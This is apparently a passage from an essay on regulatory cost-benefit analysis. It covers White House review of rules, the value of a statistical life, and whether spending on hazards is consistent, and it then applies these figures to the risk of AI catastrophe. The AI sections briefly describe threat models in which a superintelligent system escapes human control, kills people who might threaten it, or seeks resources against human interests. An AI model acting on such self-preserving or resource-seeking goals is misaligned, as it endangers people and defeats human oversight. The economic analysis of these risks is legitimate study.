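The little direct evidence on whether White House review improves rules is discouraging. *Improving Regulatory Performance* tests this using data on rules' cost-effectiveness under several presidents. Review was associated with the rejection of some inefficient rules, but it did not appear to make rules more efficient between the proposal and the final version, or to affect the cost-effectiveness of the rules that agencies implemented.

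The first result fits Morrall's table, in which the rejected rules cost far more per life saved than the issued ones. The other results may be too pessimistic. If agencies stopped drafting very expensive rules because they expected OMB to object, comparing proposed rules with final ones would not reveal that effect, and nobody can observe what agencies would have written without review.

Review could not have equalised costs. OIRA can't override a statute, so DOT had to require the train controls whatever the analysis showed. OIRA also doesn't set a single VSL, and the agencies' values converged because DOT revised its own.

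The larger limitation is that OIRA's review covers only the rules agencies send it. If it blocked every rule that cost more than $10 million per life saved, a measure that would save lives at $1 million each would still not be adopted if no agency proposed it. Blocking expensive rules saves money, but it saves lives only if somebody spends that money on cheaper protection. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants with the authority to move resources between programmes, an authority OIRA has never had.

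Under Graham, OIRA tried to fill the gap with "prompt letters" suggesting new rules. In 2001 it used one to urge the FDA to finish a rule requiring food labels to list trans fats, which contribute to heart disease, and the FDA issued the rule in 2003. But a prompt letter cannot force an agency to act, and OIRA's staff can hardly search the whole economy for neglected hazards.

Agencies' analyses are often too incomplete to compare. Robinson says that agencies often ignore several of Circular A-4's requirements, and that many analyses of major rules lack reasonably complete estimates. Some give no figures for benefits, including the one for EPA's 2026 decision on air pollution.

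Congress can also undo a rule without considering any analysis. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, it can cancel a recent rule by a simple majority if the president agrees, and the agency may not reissue the rule in substantially the same form without new legislation. Congress and the president had used the act 42 times by February 2026, and President Trump signed 38 of those resolutions. Graham and Noe object that Congress can use the act to eliminate a rule whose benefits exceed its costs but not to improve a rule.

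### Whether review leans against regulation

Driesen claims that OMB review almost always weakens protection. He examined 25 health, safety and environmental rules that, according to GAO, OMB had significantly affected between June 2001 and July 2002. In 24 cases, the changes OMB sought would have weakened or delayed protection. The other case concerned foreign aircraft repair stations and had no clear bearing on safety. Bagley and Revesz count only 17 rules from the same GAO report, apparently because they include rules that agencies changed but not those that OMB sent back.

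For six of the 25 rules, the agency had estimated that benefits exceeded costs, but OMB still opposed the rule or pressed for a weaker one. For example, EPA had proposed to halve pollution from snowmobiles and calculated that fuel savings alone would be worth more than twice the cost. After OMB objected to the analysis and asked whether some models would disappear from the market, EPA settled for a 30% cut in carbon monoxide.

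The usual reply is that cost-benefit analysis favours neither side. Sunstein, who later headed OIRA, pointed to cases in which it had led to stricter rules. They came from a book of 12 case studies by EPA economists and others. The book's editor credited economic analysis with lower costs in all 12 cases and greater benefits in five. Driesen examined those five and accepted only one, a 1985 cut in the lead content of petrol. That rule saved $1.1 billion in fuel and car maintenance, nearly twice its cost, so it would have passed a cost-benefit test without counting any health benefits.

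A strict cost-benefit test in the 1970s might have blocked the rule that produced the evidence for later limits on lead in petrol. EPA ordered an 80% cut in that lead although it could not prove that it was harming people, and an appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four. Blood tests then showed people's lead levels falling with the lead in petrol, which gave analysts the data for the 1985 rule.

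Driesen's count is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because if agencies mostly propose rules that are too strict, a fair reviewer will mostly ask for weaker ones. His six cases don't settle the matter either. They compare total benefits with total costs, and a rule can pass that test even if the last increase in strictness costs more than it is worth. To show that OMB was wrong, one would need the costs and benefits of the part it removed.

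The stronger evidence of bias is in what OMB does not examine. In the early 1980s it argued at length over whether EPA had to prepare a cost-benefit analysis to tighten the standard for particles, but cleared the repeal of a standard for hydrocarbons in two days without one. Bagley and Revesz call review a one-way ratchet because it catches rules that are too strict but rarely those that are too lax, and ignores an agency's failure to act. Graham and Noe agree with Revesz, who later ran OIRA for two years under President Biden, that cost-benefit analysis is not inherently for or against regulation. The method is neutral, but an office that applies it mainly to new restrictions will still push against regulation.

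The difference in treatment is now official policy. In October 2025 OIRA issued a memorandum on streamlining its review of deregulatory actions, which the law firm Sidley describes in *OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance* (2025). Faster review makes sense for repealing a rule that protects nobody. But when a repeal would lead to more deaths, consistency requires OIRA to ask how much money it saves per additional death, just as it asks how much a new rule costs per death prevented.

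## Is inconsistency across hazards irrational?

Asking how much each rule costs per death prevented makes sense only if large differences in the answers are a fault. Critics of risk regulation usually think they are. A review of two of Viscusi's books in The New Republic put spending at anywhere from $10,000 to more than $1 billion per life saved, called the result a "crazy-quilt pattern" and found it impossible to justify. The costliest rules in such lists mostly never took effect, but very large gaps remain between rules that did. The complaint can be set out as an argument:

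1. Every life counts equally.
2. The hazards do not differ in any other way that matters.
3. Money can move from one hazard to another.
4. So a government that spends far more to save the last life from one hazard than from another is wasting lives.

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff calls this the irrationality argument. His example in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (2006) is the British railway. The industry had spent about £585 million on equipment that makes a crash less likely when a train passes a red light, or £5 million to £20 million per life saved. A more ambitious system would cost at least £3.6 billion, or close to £100 million per passenger saved. The official value of preventing a death was a little over £1 million. About six passengers a year were dying in railway accidents, while about 3,500 people a year were dying on the roads. The money already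 spent on the railway equipment could perhaps have saved ten times as many lives if spent on road safety.

### Whether equal lives require equal spending

Even if lives count equally, it doesn't follow that governments should spend the same to protect everyone. In *Valuing Life*, Sunstein (2004) calls a uniform VSL "a serious mistake". Agencies base the VSL on what people would pay for their own safety, which varies with the type of risk and with income. He therefore favours a higher value for cancer risks and, more controversially, a lower one for rules that mainly protect the poor.

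Suppose a rule removes a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death from a poor town's tap water and adds $80 a year to each resident's bill. At a uniform VSL of $10 million, the protection counts as a $100 benefit per resident, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test. If each resident would pay only $40 for the protection, the rule makes them spend $80 on something they value at $40. In *The Value of a Statistical Life*, Sunstein (2013) calls situations like this, in which the people a rule protects also pay for it, the "Easy Cases".

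If the water company's owners pay instead, the residents get protection worth $40 to them without paying for it, and regulators who used a low VSL would deny them that protection. Sunstein accepts that a higher value for poor people may then be right. He also accepts that people misjudge risks, so what they would pay may be a poor guide to what is good for them. Still, he wants regulators to depart from cost-benefit analysis only in compelling cases, because effects on welfare and fairness are hard to measure directly.

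In *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Sunstein reports that supporters of a single value say it respects people's equality, takes harm to the poor as seriously as harm to the rich, and redistributes wealth. They also say it avoids "expressive harms", such as the insult of an official document that gives one town's deaths a lower value than another's. The claim about redistribution is wrong for the tap water rule if residents pay, because a single value then makes them spend money they would rather use for something else. The objection about insult is harder to dismiss, because most people who see the lower number will take it as a judgement of their worth, however carefully officials explain it.

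Neither view can explain the largest gaps. Automatic train controls cost about a thousand times as much per death prevented as truck brakes, and rail passengers and motorists don't differ enough in wealth to account for that.

### Fear, blame and shame

Standard risk analysis multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. Wolff argues that people also respond to the cause of a harm, and that fear, blame and shame affect how much they want to spend on preventing it.

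If one aim of safety policy is to reduce fear, spending that saves few lives may still achieve something. In a survey of about 1,000 people, the average guess was that 99 passengers a year died in British railway accidents, about 16 times the true number. Wolff doubts that people would believe officials who told them the facts, and he suggests that nearly useless safety devices could be the cheapest way to reassure them.

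That is possible, but the reassurance would have to be worth a great deal. At £100 million per life, the £3.6 billion system would save about 36 passengers, a benefit worth about £36 million at the official value. To justify the rest of the cost, Britain's roughly 60 million people would each have to value the reassurance at about £60, including those who hardly ever take a train. Responding to fear can also lead to deaths. After four people died in a derailment at Hatfield, the industry imposed speed restrictions across the network. The delays led passengers to drive instead, and by one unsourced estimate as many as five more people died on the roads in the first month.

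How much blame anyone deserves for a death depends on its cause. A house fire may start because rodents gnaw through a wire, an electrician does careless work or someone commits arson. The deaths are equally terrible, yet many people would want the government to deal with arson first. Wolff suggests that malice outrages them and that malicious people create dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. But blame is a better reason to punish the arsonist than to save fewer people. If the same money could prevent two deaths through wiring checks or one through policing, a government that chose policing would owe an explanation to the families of people killed by bad wiring.

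Shame affects institutions as well as the public. After a train crash, people may be ashamed to live in a modern country where a driver's mistake can still cause one. A railway company fears for its reputation, and a regulator wants as few deaths as possible in the industry it oversees. These concerns help explain why some organisations spend so much on safety, but they are a poor justification for it, because a death that embarrasses nobody is just as great a loss. Wolff describes these attitudes without deciding how much weight governments should give them.

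### Consent, profit and exposure

The relationship between the people who create a risk and those who bear it is a better reason for different limits. HSE's ceiling on individual risk is ten times higher for workers than for the public. A worker who blasts rock in a quarry has accepted the danger, gets paid for it and can usually leave, while the quarry's neighbours have not agreed to it. A stricter limit for the neighbours is reasonable, though less so if the worker has no other way to earn a living. Consent does not justify spending more on rail safety than on road safety, because passengers and drivers both choose to travel. If anything, it is a reason to spend more on road safety, because drivers also endanger pedestrians, who have not agreed to the risk.

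Suppose a factory owner releases arsenic over a town instead of installing filters, and donates the savings to a charity that saves more lives than the filters would have. The townspeople still have a complaint, because the owner is endangering them for profit and they never agreed to be harmed for the benefit of strangers. This is a serious objection to treating all deaths as interchangeable, and it supports a limit on the risk that anyone may impose on others. But whether the polluter makes a profit matters mainly for deciding who should pay. People living near a public power station deserve the same protection as people living near a private one that emits the same smoke.

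The number of people exposed may also matter. The American agencies that Travis and colleagues studied tolerated higher individual risks when the exposed group was small. This may save more lives for the money, but it is hard to defend to the people who face the higher risk.

None of these reasons establishes how much more to spend on preventing one kind of death than another. Surveys seldom support paying more than twice the usual amount to prevent any kind of death, so they cannot justify spending a hundred times as much per life saved on one form of travel as on another.

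### Whether savings on one rule reach another

If a government relaxes a rule that costs manufacturers $50 million and prevents one death a year, the $50 million goes to the manufacturers' owners, workers and customers. Wolff notes that a safety regulator can't tell firms to stop spending on safety and give the money to the health service. If every $100 million of lost income leads to one death, as Viscusi's formula suggests, then returning $50 million to people prevents about half a death. Relaxing the rule therefore results in a net loss of about half a life, unless someone also adopts a cheaper safety measure.

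A single authority that pays for two measures can move money between them. Congress could take money from air marshals and spend it on training armed pilots, and the NHS can fund one treatment instead of another. In such cases, unequal spending does waste lives if the measures are otherwise alike.

Like Parker, Heinzerling asks why the money for a neglected measure should come from another safety programme. Tengs and Graham didn't consider cutting tobacco subsidies or military spending on bombers. She compares this to a sick person who considers giving up only health-related purchases, such as walking shoes, to pay for a doctor's visit. But if a crash barrier would save a life for $1 million, a government that values a life at $10 million should build it whatever happens to the expensive rule. The expensive rule also needs its own defence, because people who pay $50 million for it give up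 other things they value.

### Whether anyone can compare lives with money

Some critics reject these comparisons altogether. Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey (2005), in *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions*, argue that money cannot meaningfully express the value of preventing death and disease, and call these benefits "priceless". In a debate with Ackerman and Heinzerling in *Choice Cuts*, the economist V. Kerry Smith answered that every decision implies a trade-off, and that cost-benefit analysis makes people state it openly.

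Smith is right that nobody can avoid trade-offs. Wolff points out that a speed limit of 10 miles an hour would nearly eliminate fatal road accidents, yet no one seriously proposes it. A government that allows faster driving accepts some deaths for quicker journeys, whether or not anyone does the calculation. This doesn't prove that officials have a price in mind. Their decisions may not imply any single price, since they may pay $12 million to prevent one death and refuse to pay $5 million to prevent another.

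Much of the charge of irrationality doesn't depend on putting a price on life. An analyst can see that $50 million could save fifty people instead of one just by comparing the number of deaths, and even someone who thinks life is priceless has good reason to object to saving only one. The critics have a stronger case when rules protect different things, such as a forest and a group of workers, because then the analyst can't simply count lives.

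### Testing the method on past decisions

Ackerman and colleagues also asked whether cost-benefit analysis would have approved three decisions that they regard as successes. They concluded that, with realistic figures, it would have given the wrong answer each time. Alan Carlin, an EPA economist who had co-written an analysis that Ackerman and colleagues criticise, disputes this in *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005).

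EPA had not estimated the benefits of its 1973 order to remove most of the lead from petrol. Ackerman and colleagues therefore infer that a cost-benefit requirement might have blocked the order and kept EPA from getting the data behind the 1985 rule. Carlin replies that EPA could have used reasonable assumptions or described the benefits in words. He adds that the 1973 order would almost certainly pass a cost-benefit test with today's knowledge, because removing most of a pollutant usually costs less per unit than removing the last of it.

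A break-even analysis supports Carlin. The expected cost was less than 0.1 cent a gallon, so a household that burned 1,000 gallons a year would have paid less than $1. Ackerman and colleagues convert EPA's later VSL to $1.81 million in 1974 prices. At that value, the rule would have justified its cost if it lowered the household's combined risk of death by about 1 in 1.8 million a year, even if lead did no harm to children's learning. Officials could have judged a reduction of that size likely, though they couldn't have proved it.

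The limit on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, is a harder case for Carlin. In 1974 OSHA cut the limit on workers' exposure from an emergency level of 50 parts per million to 1. It knew of at least 13 cases of a rare liver cancer among workers but could not estimate how many more would occur. Ackerman and colleagues put the expected cost at very roughly $200 million a year. The table shows how many deaths a year the rule would have had to prevent to break even, if the cancers appeared 20 years after exposure. The lower VSL, based largely on lost earnings, is one Ford used at about that time to analyze fires in its Pinto car.

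| Discount rate | VSL of $1.81 million | VSL of $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 110 | 1,000 |
| 3% | 200 | 2,000 |
| 7% | 400 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 700 | 7,000 |

The industry employed only about 7,000 people, so at the lower VSL and a 10% discount rate, the rule would have had to save the entire workforce every year.

Compliance actually cost between 7% and 25% of the forecast. One study estimated the cost at $20 million a year. If the rule prevented 13 deaths a year, it cost about $1.5 million per death. At the higher VSL, it would pass a cost-benefit test without discounting but fail at a 3% discount rate. Whether the rule was justified in hindsight therefore depends on other harms, including the brain and lung cancers that researchers later linked to the chemical. Carlin concedes that an analysis in 1974 might have counted against the rule, but thinks one with current data would probably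 support it.

The third decision, in the 1960s, was not to build two dams at the Grand Canyon. Carlin and a colleague at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that nuclear power would be slightly cheaper than the dams, which helped opponents defeat the project. Nuclear plants later cost nearly seven times what the analysis had assumed. Ackerman and colleagues say that realistic nuclear costs would have favoured the dams. Carlin answers that analysts have to use the prices of their time, and that suppliers had been offering to build nuclear plants at fixed prices. He has a point, but the analysis had a larger failing, which was to give almost no value to the canyon itself. Modern surveys try to value such places, but their estimates for major national parks differ almost a hundredfold.

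Ackerman and colleagues chose only decisions they approve of, so their test could show whether the method would have blocked good rules, but not whether it would have stopped bad ones. Their strongest evidence comes from outside the three cases. EPA estimated in 1997 that the benefits of the Clean Air Act's first 20 years were about forty times its costs. A very large share of those benefits came from reducing fine particles, whose full harm nobody knew when the law took effect. If the government had waited for proof of that harm, people would have died during the years of delay.

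Carlin's general defence is that cost-benefit analysis only advises agencies, which can still act on weak evidence if the law allows. That is less reassuring now that courts increasingly expect agencies to show that benefits justify costs. Strictly requiring numbers can also create inconsistency. Accident records make the benefits of car safety rules easy to estimate, but regulators first considering a new chemical may have only animal tests and a few deaths as evidence.

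### Which differences have a good reason

The table lists the main differences between hazards, agencies and countries, with a judgment on each. "Disputed" means that the answer depends on a moral question or that the evidence does not yet settle it.

| Difference | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Residual risk is higher where safety costs more | Justified | With the same money, equalising the risks would save fewer lives |
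| Poorer countries use a lower VSL when their own residents pay | Justified | A higher value would force people to buy safety in place of things they need more |
| The public has a stricter risk ceiling than workers | Justified, but the size of the gap is disputed | Workers are paid for the risk and can often leave |
| US agencies base their VSLs on different studies | Unjustified | The populations they protect are much the same |
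| EPA puts a dollar value on the costs of air rules but not on the deaths they prevent | Unjustified | Costs are uncertain too, and a range could express the doubt |
| One carcinogen can face four legal tests | Largely unjustified | The chemical does the same harm under each law |
| Train controls cost about 1,000 times as much per death prevented as truck brakes | Unjustified | No known difference between the deaths is nearly that large |
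| Air marshals cost over 200 times as much per life saved as cockpit doors | Unjustified, unless marshals deter many more attacks than analysts assume | Both protect the same people from the same attack |
| Some agencies give cancer deaths extra weight, and most discount later deaths | Disputed | Surveys find modest premiums, and the right discount rate is unsettled |
| Some analysts vary the value of a death by age | Disputed | Counting years and counting lives are both defensible |
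| Rescuers spend more on a known victim than a safety programme would | Disputed | A duty to rescue conflicts with the equal claims of future victims |
| Health services pay less for a year of life than regulators do | Disputed | A fixed budget explains part of the gap, but governments set the budget |

Even an unjustified difference does not tell a government what to change. Suppose officials have adopted a rule that costs $20 million per death prevented and refused one that costs $12 million, although the hazards are alike in every way that matters. They could become consistent in three ways, and each is correct at one of the values that HHS gives for a statistical life:

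- At the low value of $6.5 million, neither rule is worth its cost, so they should repeal the first.
- At the central value of $14.0 million, they should repeal the first and adopt the second.
- At the high value of $21.3 million, they should keep the first and adopt the second.

If each rule would prevent ten deaths a year, the first choice prevents none, the second prevents ten and the third prevents twenty.

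## Applying statistical-life values to AI catastrophe

A few researchers have applied the VSL to the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills most or all of humanity. They mainly worry that someone will use AI to design an extremely lethal virus, or that an AI system far more capable than people will escape human control. Neither has happened, so analysts cannot estimate the risk from past deaths, as they do for car crashes.

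The simplest calculation assumes that the disaster would kill all 340 million Americans and uses a VSL of $10 million:

value = reduction in risk × 340 million × $10 million

Reducing the risk by one in a million prevents 340 expected deaths and is worth $3.4 billion. Reducing it by one percentage point prevents 3.4 million expected deaths and is worth $34 trillion, more than the roughly $31 trillion the United States produces in a year.

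### Why multiplication fails for large risks

The first figure amounts to $10 per American, and the second to $100,000. People could pay $100,000 over many years, but larger reductions in risk would soon cost more than they could pay. Preventing certain extinction would be worth $10 million per person, or about 110 years of national output.

As people spent more on safety, they would have to give up food and housing instead of holidays long before they ran out of money, so they would want much more safety for each further dollar. The VSL can't capture that because it is a rate for small risks. An analyst needs a model in which money matters more to people as they have less of it.

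### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds such a model. He begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that 4% may not have been the right amount. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, while a country that makes AI safer protects everyone.

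In the model, a typical person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. She chooses x to maximise:

u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV

Here u is the satisfaction she gets from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the rest of her life, and β discounts it because it comes later. Jones chooses u so that halving her consumption makes each remaining dollar four times as valuable to her. The risk falls as spending rises:

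δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−ax)]

The risk without any spending is δ₀, the share of it that spending can remove is φ, and the parameter a measures how quickly spending removes that share. In Jones's main case, δ₀ is 1% over ten years and φ is one half. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He values a life at $10 million but reduces this to $7.5 million because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives. He gives no weight to future generations.

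In the model, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations. He drew the initial risk from between 0 and 2%, the VSL from between $5 million and $15 million, and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges. Across the simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raised the average to 18.4%.

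Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even for people who care only about themselves. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### The ten-year bill

The recommended spending is hard to reconcile with Jones's valuation of the risk. He calculates that eliminating all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and eliminate only two-thirds of that risk. A self-interested person would not pay that much for a benefit worth about 40% of one year's GDP. The model seems to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which makes the spending look like a tenth of its actual cost.

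Spending $31 trillion to lower the risk of AI catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points prevents 850,000 expected American deaths, at about $36 million each. Even the first part of that spending, which is the most effective, costs about $26 million per life saved. Both figures are far above the $10 million VSL.

If the model counts all ten years of spending, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, even if the initial risk is 2% or the VSL is $15 million. The simulations use the same comparison, so the 65.1% figure is probably too high as well.

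Jones could still be right to recommend heavy spending, but his case requires a higher risk, more effective spending or more beneficiaries. With the cost corrected and his other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the best level of spending is about 8% of GDP a year. Counting one future generation justifies spending about 2.7% of GDP a year even at a 1% risk.

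### If the only remedy is to slow down

Jones assumes that a country can buy safety without changing how fast AI develops. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, doubts that safety can be separated from the pace of development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. The losses from reducing the risk would then include the medicines and higher incomes that people receive later or never.

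Those losses could be large. In an earlier paper, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. He found that they should accept 33% if extra income loses its value slowly as people get richer, and 2% or less if it loses value faster. But if AI also halved death rates, even people in the second group would accept about 25%, because they would be trading one risk of death for another. Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their model, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might prefer not to develop such AI if some risk of extinction remained.

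In a response to Jones, the economist Joshua Gans argues that drastically slowing AI is the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence, and that nobody will do so because AI is too valuable. He finds this reassuring. In the usual scenario, a superintelligent system kills people because they might threaten its existence. Gans argues that people have no reason to threaten something so useful, so the system has no reason to kill them.

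This addresses only one version of the danger. Growiec and Prettner expect a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with human interests, to seek energy and raw materials whether or not anyone threatens it. Companies also replace useful software with better software, so being valuable doesn't guarantee that a system will be left running. Gans does identify an assumption that needs defending, though. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also notes that work such as Jones's assumes misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. Gans is more worried about malicious people using AI before it becomes superintelligent.

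### Who would pay

Jones doesn't specify who would do the spending. Chevalier considers national governments the natural candidates and looks at how they have handled asteroids, another threat to everyone. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent at most $3 billion on detecting asteroids and learning to deflect them, including a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless one. She guesses that this spending halved an American's yearly risk of being killed by an asteroid, which had been 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, that prevents about 4,000 expected American deaths, at a cost of about $0.75 million each.

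Europe has spent about half as much per person, and other countries almost nothing. Voters do not seem to be the obstacle, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge.

A government may save lives at a low cost per life even if it would have been willing to pay more. Chevalier's inference therefore depends on her assumption that further spending would have saved lives at the same cost. If saving more lives would have cost much more per life, the government's decision not to spend more is weaker evidence that it places a low value on life.

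Her warning about free-riding doesn't depend on that assumption. If rich countries pay for safety research, others can benefit without contributing. If rich countries slow down AI instead, poorer ones that badly need the economic gains may speed up, which would undo some of the reduction in risk.

### Shulman and Thornley's argument

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, avoid Jones's large payments by considering a specific programme. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and address nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume that the programme lowers its probability over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit to Americans:

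1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The programme lowers each one's risk by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, it prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At a VSL of $7 million, the bottom of DOT's range for 2021, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion.

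The programme passes the test under these cautious assumptions. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. That benefit is worth $517 billion, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test without counting anyone born later. Shulman and Thornley see this as an advantage. Many people who worry about extinction argue that it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. That argument could justify extreme sacrifices today for minute reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Shulman and Thornley would count benefits to future generations only to the extent that living people are willing to pay for them. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges that help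 survivors rebuild civilisation.

They expect this policy to reduce the risk of extinction almost as much as one that put future generations first, because the cheapest measures achieve most of the reduction. This is plausible, but they don't estimate the difference.

The calculation supports spending on AI less directly than it seems to. Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion in costs, of which nearly $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI. They argue that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile just for preventing another Covid-19, an argument that does not apply to AI safety research. At the same cautious values, spending $10 billion on AI would break even if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

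### How likely a catastrophe is

Published estimates of the risk differ enormously. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for AI over a century. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari warns that such answers are sensitive to wording and quotes critics who say that people already worried about extinction funded and phrased the survey. Chevalier notes that some experts put the risk as low as that of an asteroid disaster that could collapse civilisation, which is about 1 in 700,000 a year.

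In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) put the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, while specialists put it at 1.1%. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to these forecasts. It finds that removing one hundredth of the risk would be worth $3.4 billion to the United States under the superforecasters' forecast and about $125 billion under the specialists' forecast.

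The table shows the value of removing one hundredth of each risk, assuming a VSL of $10 million and no discounting. The estimates cover different periods, and the survey question and Ord's figure also include some outcomes that people would survive.

| Estimate | Risk | Value to Americans of removing a hundredth of it |
|---|---|---|
| As low as a civilisation-ending asteroid, over ten years (2025) | 0.0014% | $0.5 billion |
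| Superforecasters, by 2050 (2022) | 0.03% | $10 billion |
| Jones's main case, over ten years (2025) | 1% | $340 billion |
| Specialists, by 2050 (2022) | 1.1% | $370 billion |
| Lower survey median (published 2024) | 5% | $1.7 trillion |
| Ord's figure, used by Shulman and Thornley, over a century (2025) | 10% | $3.4 trillion |

The highest value is about 7,000 times the lowest, while HHS's high VSL is about three times its low one, so the choice of forecaster affects the result far more than the choice of VSL.

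### Whether the money would work

A large risk justifies spending only if the spending reduces it. In Jones's main case, the first $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction 22 times as large for the same money, although their figure covers three hazards. Neither figure is based on measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by imagining many worlds consistent with what we know about our own and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but the thought experiment only restates their judgement.

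Analysts can at least calculate what a budget would have to achieve. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $3.1 trillion. The reduction in risk needed to break even, without discounting, depends on whose lives count and at what value:

| Lives counted | Value per life | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 340 million Americans | $10 million | 1 in 1,100 |
| 8 billion people | $2.7 million, the OECD's world average | 1 in 7,000 |
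| 8 billion people | $10 million | 1 in 26,000 |

Counting only Americans makes sense if American taxpayers are buying protection for themselves, but it leaves out about 96% of the people the money would protect. Using each country's own VSL would value a 1 in 1,000 reduction in risk at $10,000 for an American and about $240 for a Tanzanian, although the same event would kill both. The lower figure may predict what Tanzania would contribute, but it is a poor guide to how much danger an American company may impose on Tanzanians, just as it would be for pollution that crosses a border.

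### What a road-safety number can support

Spending $3.1 trillion over ten years comes to about $9,100 per American for a risk reduction of about 1 in 1,100. That reduction is near the upper end of what EPA's rules usually provide, so the VSL is still of some use at this scale. For much larger reductions, the estimated value depends on the shape of an assumed utility function, and no wage study has tested how people would trade half their income for survival.

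The VSL's ordinary weaknesses also matter when a programme narrowly passes a cost-benefit test. The largest correction for selective publication in wage studies would cut a VSL of $10 million to $2 million. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of the benefit would then fall from $646 billion to about $185 billion, and the programme would fail. They also calculate a benefit of $412 billion at $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year. At the top of NICE's standard range, about $47,000, the benefit would be about $194 billion. If the programme lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, it passes at all these values.

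Extinction also differs in kind from the individual deaths on which the VSL is based. A worker who accepts extra pay for a dangerous job expects his family and country to survive him. Chevalier and Lashkari both question whether the end of humanity is only the sum of everyone's deaths. It might be worse, because it would also end everything people hoped to leave behind. Some philosophers doubt that extinction would be bad apart from the harm to people alive at the time. The VSL can't settle this disagreement, because it measures only what people will pay to lower their own risk.

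The case for modest programmes depends less on the value assigned to humanity's survival. Even at a VSL of $2 million, $10 billion for AI safety would need to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 18,000 to break even. Officials can ask whether a particular programme would plausibly achieve that reduction without first agreeing on what humanity's survival is worth.

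## Choosing a risk tolerance for AI from inconsistent precedents

A break-even calculation can show whether a safety programme is worth its cost. A government also has to decide how much risk AI companies may impose on everyone else. Officials would normally start from the limits they already apply to other hazards, but those limits vary widely.

### A thousandfold range

If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying in it equals the yearly probability that it happens. A regulator can therefore apply any limit on individual yearly risk to the probability of the catastrophe. The table uses three figures from one regulator, Britain's HSE, in this way.

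| HSE figure | Yearly probability of the catastrophe | Expected American deaths a year | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 340,000 | 9.5% |
| Ceiling for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | 1% |
| Usually low enough to leave alone | 1 in a million | 340 | 0.01% |

Limits on large accidents vary even more. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that the yearly probability regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The first figure comes from British rules on transporting dangerous substances, and the second from Swiss rules on tunnels and fixed installations.

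### As safe as an airliner

Some writers think AI should meet society's strictest safety standards. Zamalloa-Chion, who collected risk limits from many fields, argues that people who risk everyone's lives should accept much less risk than skyscraper designers. Engineers demand more safety when more people are in danger. In his list, the European building standard sets a target for the yearly chance of failure of about 13 in a million for farm buildings and 0.1 in a million for concert halls.

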